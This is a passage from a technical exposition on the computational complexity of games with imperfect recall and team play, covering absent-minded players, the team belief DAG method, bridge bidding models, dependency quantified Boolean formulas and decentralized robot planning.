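which is largest at p = √2 − 1, or about 0.414, where it equals 4√2 − 6, or about −0.343. No fraction equals this probability, so a computer cannot write the best strategy down digit by digit. Researchers therefore ask whether some strategy reaches a given payoff, or look for one that comes close.

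Game theorists call this player absent-minded, because one of her information sets contains two histories on the same path. If she uses a mixed strategy, picking a pure strategy at random before the game, she makes the same move three times and gets −1 at best. A behaviour strategy can therefore do something that no mixed strategy can, so Kuhn's theorem fails here in the opposite direction from the case of Ann's forgotten card.

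Hansen and colleagues prove that finding the best behaviour strategy is NP-hard even for one absent-minded player in a game without chance. Instead of chance, the player's own random moves pick a clause from a formula with 2ᵏ clauses. She makes 2k left-or-right moves without knowing how many she has made, and each pair encodes one bit, with left then right as 0 and right then left as 1. Two equal moves in a pair end the game with payoff 0. The k bits determine the clause, and the player then chooses a truth value for each of its variables, knowing the variable but not the clause. She wins 1 if her values satisfy the clause.

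If she goes left with probability p, she reaches each clause with the same probability, (p(1 − p))ᵏ, which is at most 1/m². Her best chance of winning is therefore 1/m if the formula is satisfiable, and less if it is not. For the eight clauses on x, y and z, her best chance is 7/64, compared with 8/64 for a satisfiable formula of the same length.

In this game, every pure strategy makes the same move twice at the start and gets 0. Finding the best pure strategy in a one-player game without chance is always easy, because one can check for each ending whether the player can reach it without making different moves in the same information set. This game is easy for pure strategies and hard for randomised ones, the reverse of the subset-sum game.

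Absent-mindedness can also leave a game with no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. In another game from the same paper, player 1 chooses a clause twice without remembering the first choice, and loses m³ if the two choices differ. Player 2 then sets the variables in the clause without knowing which clause it is, and loses 1 if the clause is false. The penalty forces player 1 to choose one clause nearly all the time, so player 2 can set the variables to satisfy it. If the formula is unsatisfiable, those values make some other clause false, and player 1 gains by switching to it, so there is no equilibrium. An equilibrium exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether there is one is NP-hard.

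*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) explains why such games are hard. A forgetful player's expected payoff is a polynomial in her probabilities, and any polynomial can be turned into a one-player game. Solving the games is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials. The paper shows that the problem is NP-hard even with a single information set and a tree three moves deep. It also cites a proof that the exact version is complete for ∃R, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class lies between NP and PSPACE.

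A theorem that Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 gives a simple example. An absent-minded player names a member of a social network, forgets doing so, and names a member again. She wins if the two people are friends. If the largest group of mutual friends has c members, her best chance of winning is 1 − 1/c, which she gets by naming each of them with equal probability. Knowing whether she can win with probability at least 299/300 would tell her whether the network contains 300 mutual friends. Deciding whether a network contains a group of mutual friends of a given size is a standard NP-hard problem.

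Not all forgetting has this effect. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) study games in which a player's loss of information can always be traced to forgetting one of her own past actions. These games can be solved in polynomial time. They show how to convert any game without absent-mindedness into this form, but the converted game may be exponentially larger.

### From a family of games to one game

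These worst-case results have little bearing on how hard any one game is. The eight-clause game is easy because one can try all eight of Carol's assignments by hand. In practice, even many industrial satisfiability problems with thousands of variables can be solved by programs that use conflict-driven clause learning, which adds a new clause after each dead end to avoid repeating it.

The hardness of team games in general does not imply that bridge, which is one of them, is hard. A reduction has to turn every formula into a position of the specific game, using only the deals and moves its rules allow. Ann and Carol's game was designed to make this possible. A hardness proof for bridge would also have to allow decks of any size.

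The hardness results also depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which was still open on 3 December 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and does not expect AI to settle it soon. Ten days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers had regarded this as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, but it does not imply the conjecture. Even a proof that P = NP might not lead to an algorithm fast enough to use, as Basu and Sabin (2026) point out in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

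Some more precise lower bounds rest on the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption that has since failed. It held that the time needed to solve satisfiability with three literals per clause must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Fortnow's post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 4 November 2026) refers to an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, although he expects it never to beat clause learning in practice. Carminati and colleagues had used the hypothesis to argue that their method for team games is close to the best possible, so that argument no longer holds. Their completeness results and the reductions from satisfiability and subset sum do not use the hypothesis.

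## Team games: partners who hold different cards

In bridge, North and South play against East and West, and during the bidding each player sees only their own hand. In poker, two players may secretly agree to pool their winnings and play against a third. In both cases the partners want the same result, hold different cards and cannot tell each other what they hold. The satisfiability game showed that finding the best play for such a pair can be NP-hard even without an opponent. Still, computers can solve some team games with more than a million histories in under a minute. The difficulty depends mainly on how many different hands the partners may hold.

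### A team as one player who forgets

One can turn a partnership into one player by keeping the game tree and giving both partners' information sets to a single player. If Ann and Carol are partners, the merged player has imperfect recall, because she forgets Ann's card when it is Carol's turn. Conversely, one can split a player with imperfect recall into a team with one member for each information set, so no member has anything to forget.

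If the partners can secretly show each other their cards, the merged player has perfect recall. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2022) point out in *Team Belief DAG* that the sequence form then works as usual.

In three-player Kuhn poker, each player antes, draws one card and may check or bet, and after a bet the other two fold or call. Each deal leads to 12 decisions and 13 endings. With eight cards there are 336 deals, so the tree has 336 × 25 + 1 = 8,401 histories. Suppose Ann and Carol, who sit first and second, are partners. They have 64 information sets between them, one for each of 8 cards at each of their 8 public decision points. If they could see each other's cards, they would have 56 × 8 = 448 information sets, but the game would be a routine linear program. With their cards hidden from each other, it belongs to a family of games that is NP-hard to solve.

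### A joint plan or separate coins

The merged player uses a mixed strategy if the partners draw a joint plan at random before the game, and a behaviour strategy if each partner randomises alone. The merged player has imperfect recall, so Kuhn's theorem does not apply and the joint plan can be worth more than independent randomising.

In an example from Carminati and colleagues, chance draws a bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and shows it only to Ann. She announces 0 or 1 to everyone. Carol and Bob then each guess the bit without hearing the other's guess. Ann and Carol win 1 if Carol is right and Bob is wrong, and otherwise they lose 1.

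Suppose first that the partners randomise separately. After Ann's announcement, let q be the probability that the bit is 1 and r the probability that Carol guesses 1. The partners win with probability (1 − q)(1 − r) if Bob guesses 1, and with probability qr if he guesses 0. The product of these two probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4. Bob can therefore limit the partners' chance of winning to 1/4, which limits their average payoff to −1/2. They can do no better than ignore the announcement and guess at random.

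Suppose Ann and Carol toss a coin before the game. On heads, Ann announces the true bit and Carol repeats it. On tails, Ann announces the opposite and Carol reverses it. Carol is always right. Bob doesn't know how the coin fell, so he learns nothing from the announcement and is wrong half the time, which makes the average 0. No plan guarantees a higher average, since Bob can always guess at random.

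The minimax theorem also depends on the joint plan. Averaging two joint plans gives another joint plan, so the game has the same value whichever side commits to its strategy first. This can fail when partners randomise separately, because averaging two pairs of separate strategies usually doesn't give another such pair. In this example, partners who randomise separately can guarantee only −1/2, but Bob cannot hold them below 0, because once his strategy is fixed they have a best reply that needs no randomness.

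### A coordinator who sees no cards

Carminati and colleagues solve team games by converting them into games with perfect recall. They imagine a coordinator at the poker table who sees the betting but nobody's cards. Because the coordinator does not know which card Ann holds, he gives her a prescription, a list with one action for every card she may have. Ann looks at her card and plays the action listed for it.

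The coordinator also keeps a belief, the set of histories still possible given what he has seen and prescribed. A hand of the eight-card game goes like this, with Bob's card left out because it affects none of these steps.

1. After the deal, the belief contains 56 pairs of cards for Ann and Carol.
2. The coordinator chooses one of 2⁸ = 256 prescriptions for Ann, such as "bet with the 7 or the 8 and check with anything else".
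3. Ann acts. If she bets, 14 pairs remain in the belief, and if she checks, 42 remain.
4. The coordinator chooses a prescription for Carol, with an action for each card she may still hold. Bob then acts, and play continues in the same way until the hand ends.

The coordinator has perfect recall, because he remembers all his prescriptions and everything he has seen. The partners can play without him if they draw one of his pure strategies at random before the game and memorise it. During play, each partner can work out what he would prescribe, since this depends only on actions that everyone sees. Bob sees the actions but does not know which strategy they drew. In the game with the bit, "announce the opposite" is one of the four prescriptions for Ann. If the coordinator prescribes it and Ann announces 0, he knows that the bit is 1 and tells Carol to guess 1.

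Outside poker, what the partners jointly know is less obvious, so the method needs a general rule. Two histories of the same length are linked if one of the team's information sets contains both of them or a continuation of each. After every move, these links divide the histories that are still possible into groups, and the coordinator learns which group contains the real one. This is safe because no partner will ever confuse histories from different groups. The rule assumes that players always know how many moves have been made.

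In the resulting belief game, each move of the original game becomes three moves, a prescription from each side and then the action itself. Carminati and colleagues prove that the pure strategies of the two games match one to one and have the same payoffs. Any method for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall can therefore solve the team game.

### Merging equal beliefs

The belief game can be very large. In the eight-card game, the prescriptions for Ann's opening and Carol's reply alone give about 130,000 combinations. The belief game also contains a separate copy of each belief for every series of prescriptions that leads to it, although what can happen next depends only on the belief.

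Carminati and colleagues therefore merge all the copies of each belief into one node, which turns the coordinator's tree into a graph where several routes can lead to the same node. They call it the team belief DAG (for directed acyclic graph), and their algorithm builds it directly from the original game. The sequence-form equations carry over with one change. The probabilities of the prescriptions at a belief add up to the total probability of all the routes that lead there, rather than to the probability of a single sequence, as the actions at an information set do in two-player Kuhn poker.

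The graph can be exponentially smaller than the belief game. Suppose one ending of the game with the bit starts a new copy of the game, and this repeats for many rounds. At the start of each round, the belief contains a single history, no matter how the partners got there. The graph therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds, while the belief game grows exponentially.

These are the sizes for three-player Kuhn poker with Ann and Carol as partners.

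| Cards in the deck | Histories | Histories in the belief game | Edges in the pair's graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 151 | 2,119 | 918 |
| 4 | 601 | 45,049 | 6,711 |
| 6 | 3,001 | 6,768,601 | 336,944 |
| 8 | 8,401 | 617,929,873 | 15,564,765 |

Bob's graph has only 96 edges in the eight-card game, because he has perfect recall and his side of the problem does not grow.

Counterfactual regret minimisation produces the same strategies on the graph as on the belief game, and each pass over the graph takes time proportional to its number of edges. For eight cards, Carminati and colleagues needed 66 seconds to build the graph. The solver then took 4.7 seconds to reach an error of 0.001 and 32 seconds to reach 0.0001. The pair's value is −0.019, so even with the best joint plan they lose slightly to Bob, who acts last.

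An older method, column generation, solved the same game in a third of a second. It starts with a few joint pure plans for each side and solves the game restricted to those. It then finds each side's best reply, adds those replies to the plans and repeats. Finding a team's best reply is NP-hard, so the method uses a commercial integer-programming solver for that step. The next table compares the two methods at an error of 0.0001.

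| Three-player game, two against one | Histories | Graph method (build + solve) | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 66 s + 32 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | Out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks, 1 bet per round | 98,606 | 16 s + 5 s | 28 min |
| Liar's Dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 63 s + 88 s | 3 h 19 min |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, up to 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 18 s + 25 s | Over 6 h |

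For the graph method, the largest tree in the table is the second easiest, after the 98,606-history game, while one of the smallest exhausts its 60 gigabytes of memory. Column generation shows nearly the opposite pattern. It works well on eight-card Kuhn poker, where the partners have 64 information sets, but less well on the largest Leduc game, where they have 99,168.

### Information complexity

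Carminati and colleagues explain the graph method's results with a number k, the information complexity, which measures how much the partners' knowledge differs. For each group of linked histories, including any that earlier prescriptions would rule out, they list every partner's most recent information set at each history and count the different sets on the list. The highest count for any group is k. If the partners always know the same things, k is 1.

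In the game with the bit, k is 3. After Ann announces 1, the list contains her two information sets, one for each value of the bit, and Carol's single information set. In a game with only private types and public moves, k is at most the number of partners times the number of types. Eight-card Kuhn poker has k = 2 × 8 = 16, and the largest Leduc game in the table has k = 4, since only the ranks matter. In four-player Texas hold'em with two teams of two, each partner has one of 1,326 hands, so k is at most 2 × 1,326 = 2,652.

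If |H| is the number of histories and b is the largest number of actions at any information set, each side's graph has at most

|H| × (b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹

edges. To see why, fix one group of linked histories. At each of the k information sets on its list, a pure strategy either never gets there or takes one of b actions, which leaves at most (b + 1)ᵏ possibilities. Each possibility determines which histories in the group can occur and what happens at them, and it accounts for at most b edges per history. Adding up the groups gives the bound.

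For eight-card Kuhn poker the bound is 8,401 × 3¹⁷, or about 10¹², roughly 70,000 times the true size. In hold'em the bound is far too large to be useful. Bets are public, so partners remember all the team's past actions. Carminati and colleagues show that, in this case, replacing each choice among many actions with a series of two-way choices reduces the time per pass to about 3ᵏ × |H| × log(number of actions). With k = 2,652, 3ᵏ alone has 1,266 digits. This is an upper bound on the time one method takes, so it does not prove that four-player hold'em is hard.

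An algorithm would be much better if its running time had the form f(k) × (a polynomial in |H|) for some function f, however fast f grew. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable, and they form the class FPT. Carminati and colleagues show that team games are probably not in FPT by taking the problem of finding c people in a social network who are all friends with one another and turning it into a team game. Chance privately gives Ann and Carol each a number from 1 to c, and each names a person. To win, they must name the same person if their numbers are equal, and two people who are friends if their numbers differ. They can guarantee a win exactly when the network contains c such people, by agreeing beforehand which person goes with which number.

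The partners have 2c information sets, so k is at most 2c. With 1,000 people and c = 10, the tree has about 100 million histories, but there are 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten people. An algorithm of the desired form for team games would make the friends problem fixed-parameter tractable. If FPT ≠ W[1], as conjectured, no such algorithm exists, and the number of actions b has to appear in the bound.

The other lower bound limits how slowly the running time can grow with k. It comes from a version of the satisfiability game in which the partner who sets the variables moves first and k equals the number of variables. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, it follows that no algorithm for team games runs in time 2^o(k) × (a polynomial in |H|), where o(k) stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than k, such as √k. According to Fortnow's post of 4 November 2026, an algorithm has since refuted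 the hypothesis, which leaves this bound without a proof. The bound from the friends problem needs only FPT ≠ W[1], a weaker assumption that could still hold.

### Two teams against each other

Zhang and colleagues settled the exact complexity of team games with randomised play. The table gives the complexity of deciding whether Ann's side can guarantee a given amount when the game is written out as an explicit tree. The entry for a single player against a team comes from *Combinatorial Games with Incomplete Information* by Li, Zanuttini and Ventos.

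| Ann's side | Against Bob alone | Against a team |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | P | coNP-complete |
| A team with a joint random plan | NP-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| A team that randomises separately | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

The problem is easier against a team when the strategy can be a joint plan, because joint plans form a convex set. An algorithm can propose a plan and use an NP oracle to find the rival team's best reply. If the reply beats the plan, it rules out a region of other plans too, and a polynomial number of oracle calls is enough. This approach fails for separate strategies because they do not form a convex set.

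To prove that the joint-plan problem is at least as hard as any problem in Δ₂ᴾ, Carminati and colleagues make two teams of three compete over a logical formula. Chance shows each player a variable, and the player sets it to true or false. A team incurs a heavy penalty if its members set the same variable differently or make a clause false. One player on each team also earns a bonus for setting a variable to true, and the bonus halves from each variable to the next, so both teams want the satisfying assignment that is largest when read as a binary number. One team loses an extra 1 if it sets the last variable to false. The value of the game is 0 exactly when the largest satisfying assignment makes the last variable true, and deciding whether it does is a known Δ₂ᴾ-complete problem.

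The proof does not need chance. Each team can have an extra player instead, and these two players each secretly pick a number for each variable that chance would have drawn. The sum of their numbers, modulo the number of variables, determines the variable. If either player picks at random, the sum is random, so neither team can bias it.

Partners who randomise separately might settle for any Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker requirement because it only rules out gains by one player changing strategy alone. Suppose two partners win 2 if both go right, 1 if both go left and 0 otherwise. Both going left is an equilibrium, although they would gain by switching together. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players against two, even when the game is written as a payoff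 table and even if the permitted error shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game. Team games are in this sense as hard as general-sum games. For a team against a single opponent, the problem is complete for CLS, a class inside PPAD, but that hardness result requires an exponentially small error. It is still unknown whether allowing a fixed error makes the problem easy for small teams.

### Bidding in bridge

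Bridge starts with an auction in which partners use their bids partly to describe their hands. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, model the auction and replace the card play with a table. Four players take turns either passing or bidding a number higher than the last bid, up to n. After three passes in a row, the last bidder becomes the declarer. The table gives the number that each player could make as declarer for each deal. If the declarer's number is at least the bid, the declarer's team wins the amount of the bid. Otherwise it loses that amount.

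In the first example, bids go up to 5. North and South each hold a spade or a diamond with equal probability, and East and West hold nothing and can make nothing.

| North holds | South holds | North can make | South can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond | Spade | 0 | 2 |
| Spade | Diamond | 2 | 0 |
| Spade | Spade | 4 | 2 |

North passes with a diamond and bids 2 with a spade. If North bids 2 and South also has a spade, South bids 3. South could not make 3, but North learns from the bid that South has a spade, and bids 4. The pair wins 0, 2, 2 and 4 in the four deals, for an average of 2. East can prevent this signal by bidding 3 over North's 2. The pair then wins 3 in both deals where North has a spade, instead of 2 in one and 4 in the other, so the average is unchanged.

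A game like this is hard partly because a strategy has to cover so many auctions. Gimbert and colleagues show that if only K different deals are possible, finding the best pure strategy for a team without opponents takes time on the order of Nᴷ in a tree with N nodes, which is polynomial for a fixed K. With opponents, the problem stays NP-complete even when K is fixed. Bridge has about 5 × 10²⁸ deals, so the polynomial result does not help there.

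They also consider strategies in which a player always passes after their first turn, and state that computing the maxmin value over these strategies takes time proportional to the number of deals times (n + 1)⁴. They count North's strategies as the number of hands times n + 1. But a strategy assigns a bid to every hand, so with h hands there are (n + 1)ʰ ways to choose an opening bid, which gives 36 rather than 12 in the example above. The stated running time therefore needs a different justification.

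The restriction can also lower the best average. In the example, it falls from 2 to 1.5 because North can no longer bid 2 and later raise to 4. In another of their examples, the restriction does not lower the average. Only North has private information there, a hand that is one of six possibilities. With three of the hands, North bids the right contract at once, and with the other three, South can tell from North's opening call which contract to bid.

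### Private types are enough

In bridge, every bid and every card played is public, and chance acts only at the deal. Games of this kind obey the product rule from Liar's Dice if the same moves are available whatever private types chance draws at the start. In 2024, Li and colleagues showed that, for every combination of what the two sides know, finding the best guarantee in these games is as hard as in general games with chance, including those with hidden moves or later dice rolls. This holds for pure, mixed and behaviour strategies.

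One reduction uses a map of towns and roads. Chance picks a road and shows it only to Ann. She names a town, and Bob, who hears it, names a road. Ann wins if her town lies at one end of the chosen road and Bob has not named that road. If she uses a pure strategy, Bob can work out which roads would lead her to name a given town, and he names one of them. She therefore loses on one road for every town she uses, so she wants to use as few towns as possible. If the map has only five roads and they all meet in one town, she always names that town and wins four times out of five. On larger maps she has to find the smallest set of towns that touches every road, which is an NP-hard problem. Ann knows everything in this game, and finding her best strategy is hard only because she may not randomise.

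Team games stay hard to solve even if the partners may randomise. The proofs use the satisfiability game and its relatives, in which partners must answer without adapting to each other. This is a problem when moves are public, because Carol hears Ann's answer before she gives her own. Li and colleagues get around it by having chance give each partner a random bit that only she sees. Each partner then calls out 0 or 1. Her real answer is her call if her bit is 0 and the opposite if it is 1. The partners win if their real answers match.

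The partners can always win by agreeing on an answer beforehand and disguising it with their bits. Each call is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, and nobody who hears it learns anything about the answer. Ann cannot use her call to pass Carol information instead. If she always calls 0, for example, her real answer depends on her bit, which Carol does not know, so they lose half the time. The bits force the partners to choose their answers independently, as if they had moved at the same time.

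The game can encode a harder problem if chance also gives each partner a private question. Partners with the same question must give the same real answer, and partners with different questions must give answers that satisfy a rule. For the friends problem, the questions are people, each answer is whether that person belongs to the group, and the rule forbids including two people who are not friends. With m questions, chance chooses among only 4m² combinations of questions and bits, and the public part of the tree has seven nodes. Larger teams can encode satisfiability in the same way.

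Some later chance moves also fit this format. If the number and timing of the dice rolls are fixed in advance, chance can make all the rolls at the start and keep the results hidden until they are needed.

Bridge card play belongs to this family too. The declarer plays both their own cards and their partner's, which lie face up on the table, so the declarer counts as one player with perfect recall. The two defenders form a team but see different hands. For games with this structure, deciding whether the declarer can guarantee a given result is Σ₂ᴾ-complete with pure strategies and coNP-complete with randomised ones.

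## Games given by their rules instead of their trees

The rules of bridge fit in a booklet, but nobody could write out its game tree, so a method that takes time polynomial in the size of the tree is little help. A small change to the rules can also enlarge the tree enormously, as happened when the stakes in competition no-limit hold'em changed in 2010.

When a game is given by its rules, it is more natural to measure the work against the length of the rules. A game with n two-way choices in a row has 2ⁿ endings, so reading the whole tree takes time exponential in that length. Research on history filtering showed that even finding one history that fits what the players have seen can be hard.

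### Compact Boolean games

Li and colleagues study a very simple kind of rulebook, which they call a compact Boolean game. It consists of an ordered list of true-or-false variables and a formula. Each variable has an owner (chance, Ann's side or Bob's side) and a list of the earlier variables that the owner sees before setting it. Chance sets each of its variables by tossing a fair coin. Once every variable has a value, Ann's side gets 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false.

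The lists determine what each side knows. A side has perfect information if all its lists contain every earlier variable. It has perfect recall if each of its lists contains everything on its previous lists and all the variables it has already set. A side without perfect recall is a team, with a separate partner for each variable if necessary.

In one small game, chance sets x₁ and x₂, then Ann sets y₁ and her partner Carol sets y₂. They win if y₁ = x₂ and y₂ = x₁. If both see x₁ and x₂, they can copy the right values and always win. If Ann sees only x₁ and Carol sees only x₂, each has to name the value that only the other knows.

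| Measure | Both see everything | Each sees only her own x |
|---|---|---|
| Histories in the tree | 31 | 31 |
| Ann's information sets | 4 | 2 |
| Carol's information sets | 8 | 2 |
| Joint pure strategies | 2⁴ × 2⁸ = 4,096 | 2² × 2² = 16 |
| Joint pure strategies that always win | 16 | 0 |

In the second version, the value Ann names equals x₂ exactly half the time, whatever she names, so the partners cannot win more than half the time. They win half the time if each names the value she sees, because they then win whenever x₁ = x₂. They do equally well if each names the opposite value, which wins whenever x₁ and x₂ differ. If both guess at random, they win only a quarter of the time.

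If Bob, rather than chance, sets x₁ and x₂, he can defeat any pure strategy, so the partners' pure strategies guarantee them a winning probability of 0. They can still guarantee 1/2 by tossing a coin before the game to choose between their two good plans. If they randomise separately, they can guarantee only 1/4. The product of their winning probabilities for the four possible pairs of values is at most (1/4)⁴, so at least one of the four is 1/4 or less, and Bob can choose that pair.

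### Strategies too long to write down

A variable that depends on n others has 2ⁿ information sets, one for each combination of their values. A pure strategy for it is a table with one entry per information set, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) pure strategies. With n = 5 there are about 4.3 billion, and with n = 10 about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Dudík and Gordon describe the same growth in games played over time, where the number of situations can grow exponentially with the number of time steps and the number of pure strategies doubly exponentially.

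At one bit per entry, a table for n = 40 takes up 137 gigabytes, and one for n = 80 about 150 billion terabytes. Some tables have short descriptions, such as "name the value you see", but most do not, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables.

Long strategies do not by themselves make a game hard. Strategies are just as long when everyone sees everything, but a program can then find out who wins without storing one. It tries each value of the first variable, for each of these it tries each value of the second, and so on. It keeps the better result for Ann at her variables, the worse result for her at Bob's, and the average at chance's. It stores only the current value of each variable and one partial result per variable. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ endings, so the program takes far too long to be practical, but it uses very little memory. The problem is therefore in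 PSPACE.

Hidden information breaks this method because the branches can no longer be solved separately. In the small game, Ann has to make the same choice after (0, 0) as after (0, 1), so a program must remember her choice from one branch when it reaches the other. If Ann sees n variables and Carol sees n different ones, the program may have to remember 2ⁿ choices for each player. A program can instead guess both players' tables of choices in full and check them against every possible line of play. The guess is exponentially long and the check takes exponential time, so the problem is in NEXP.

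### Dependency quantified formulas

Logicians have studied the same two kinds of problem as formulas. A quantified Boolean formula has the form "for every x₁ there is a y₁ such that for every x₂ there is a y₂ such that…", followed by an ordinary formula. Each y may depend on all the variables before it, so the formula describes a compact Boolean game with perfect information and no chance. Deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

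A dependency quantified Boolean formula lists what each y may depend on. The small game with Bob in place of chance becomes

∀x₁ ∀x₂ ∃y₁(x₁) ∃y₂(x₂): y₁ = x₂ and y₂ = x₁,

where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The formula is true if there are functions, one for each y and using only the variables in its brackets, that satisfy the last part for all values of the x's. These functions are the partners' strategies. This formula is false, but it becomes true if both y's may depend on both x's. *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019), which adds chance variables to such formulas, traces the idea to Peterson and Reif (1979), in *Multiple-person alternation*. Peterson, Reif and Azhar (2001), in *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information*, proved that deciding whether these formulas are true is NEXP-complete.

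The three-colouring game for two partners shows why these games are hard. The map may now have 2ⁿ countries, as long as a short formula determines which pairs share a border. Bob sets n variables to choose Ann's country and n more to choose Carol's, and each partner names a colour using two variables of her own. A winning strategy for the partners is a colouring of the whole map, and with n = 30, a page of rules describes a map with over a billion countries. *Reducing NEXP-complete problems to DQBF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) translates this colouring problem and many others, including subset sum on exponentially long lists generated by a short circuit, into dependency quantified formulas.

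*Model Counting for Dependency Quantified Boolean Formulas* (2025) cites a 2023 proof by Fung and Tan that deciding whether such a formula is true is NEXP-complete even with three dependent variables (the y's) and any number of x's. With two y's, deciding is PSPACE-complete, but counting the winning strategies is as hard as with any larger number of them.

The difficulty also depends on the last part of the formula. In a Horn formula, each clause contains at most one variable without a "not". *On the Complexity of Horn and Krom Fragments of Second-Order Boolean Logic* (2020) shows that solving Horn formulas with dependency lists is no harder than ordinary Horn satisfiability, which is in P. The problem is also easy when every clause has at most two literals. The small game satisfies both conditions, since y₁ = x₂ means "y₁ or not x₂" and "x₂ or not y₁". Larger games with this structure are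 therefore easy, even though the partners cannot see each other's variables.

### From the explicit tree to the rules

Li and colleagues find the complexity of the best pure guarantee in compact games for the same combinations of knowledge and chance as in explicit trees. Each cell gives the class for compact games before the slash and the class for explicit trees after it. The problem is complete for every class listed except P.

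| Ann's side | No chance, any opponent | Chance, Bob sees everything | Chance, Bob has perfect recall | Chance, Bob's side is a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees everything | PSPACE / P | PSPACE / P | NEXP / NP | NEXPᴺᴾ / Σ₂ᴾ |
| Perfect recall | PSPACE / P | NEXP / NP | NEXP / NP | NEXPᴺᴾ / Σ₂ᴾ |
| Team | NEXP / NP | NEXP / NP | NEXP / NP | NEXPᴺᴾ / Σ₂ᴾ |

The upper bounds for NEXP and NEXPᴺᴾ come from writing out the tree, which takes exponential time, and then running the explicit-tree method on it. This approach would put the first group of problems only in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. They are in PSPACE because play lasts only as many moves as there are variables, so a program can work through the tree with little memory. Hansen and colleagues' method for games without chance, in which Ann may have hidden information but must have perfect recall, can also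 be run this way.

Each lower bound needs its own reduction, since the bounds for explicit trees do not carry over automatically. The reduction for a fully informed Ann uses a board of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ squares, which she has to cover with coloured tiles so that touching sides match. Chance picks a square, and Ann sees it and then names a tile. Bob, who sees neither the square nor the tile, tries to catch a mistake by naming two neighbouring squares and two tiles that clash there. Ann gets 1/2 if chance picked one of Bob's squares and her tile is the one he named for it. She gets 0 if her tile breaks a rule by itself, for example by having the wrong colour at the edge of the board, and 1 otherwise.

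If a legal tiling exists and Ann follows it, Bob's two clashing tiles cannot both be hers, so he catches her on at most one of the 4ⁿ squares. She therefore averages at least 1 − 1/(2 × 4ⁿ). If no legal tiling exists, Bob can either name a real clash and catch her on two squares, or rely on a square where her tile breaks a rule by itself. Either way, her average is at most 1 − 1/4ⁿ.

With n = 10 and four kinds of tile, this takes only 67 variables, but Ann has about 10⁶³¹'³⁰⁶ pure strategies. She sees everything, but she must consider the other squares when choosing the tile for one, because Bob makes the same accusation whichever square chance picks. The two guarantees differ by only about one part in two million, so this reduction does not rule out a fast approximate answer.

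The table covers only pure strategies. If both players have perfect recall and may randomise, an algorithm can write out the tree and solve the linear program, so the problem is in EXP. Randomising does not help a team that faces only chance, so that case stays NEXP-complete.

### Other kinds of rulebook

Few real games come as lists of true-or-false variables, so Li and colleagues also define a much more general format, the oracle game. An oracle game has up to 2ⁿ histories, each named by an n-bit number, and is given by five programs. Four of them take a history and list the possible next histories, identify who moves, and compute chance's probabilities and the final payoffs. The fifth checks whether two histories are in the same information set. Each program may use at most n bits of memory, and play may last at most n moves. Checkers on a board of any size fits this format if the number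 of moves is limited.

Li and colleagues prove all their lower bounds for compact Boolean games and all their upper bounds for oracle games, so the complexities in the table hold for any reasonable way of specifying rules between these two extremes. The programs in an oracle game may take exponential time as long as they use little memory, so slow rules do not make the worst case harder. They leave open how oracle games relate to the languages used to describe games to general game-playing programs.

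### Teams of robots

Planning for robots becomes harder in the same way when there is more than one robot. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which a robot's action and chance determine the next state and a reward. Finding the best plan for a limited number of steps is in P if the robot sees the state, and PSPACE-complete if it gets only partial observations.

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (conference paper 2000, online 2013), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman study robots that work together but cannot share what they see, such as two robots pushing a box. They prove that planning for two or more such robots is NEXP-complete when there are fewer steps than states.

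The proof also uses tiles. Chance picks two squares of a large board, one bit at a time, and shows each robot the bits of one square. Each robot then names a tile. They lose 1 if they name different tiles for the same square, if they name tiles that clash on neighbouring squares, or if the first robot is shown the top left corner and names the wrong starting tile. They can avoid losing exactly when a legal tiling exists. On a board of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, picking the two squares takes 40 coin tosses, and each robot's plan has to cover 1,048,576 squares.

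The hard part of the proof is checking the tiles without storing the two squares, because storing them would take exponentially many states. The process stores only how the squares relate to each other, which it works out as the bits arrive. For example, to test whether one number is one more than another, it compares their bits from last to first. For 5 (0101) and 6 (0110), the pairs are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The second number is one more than the first exactly when there are zero or more (1, 0) pairs, then one (0, 1), then only equal pairs. Checking for this pattern takes only a few states.

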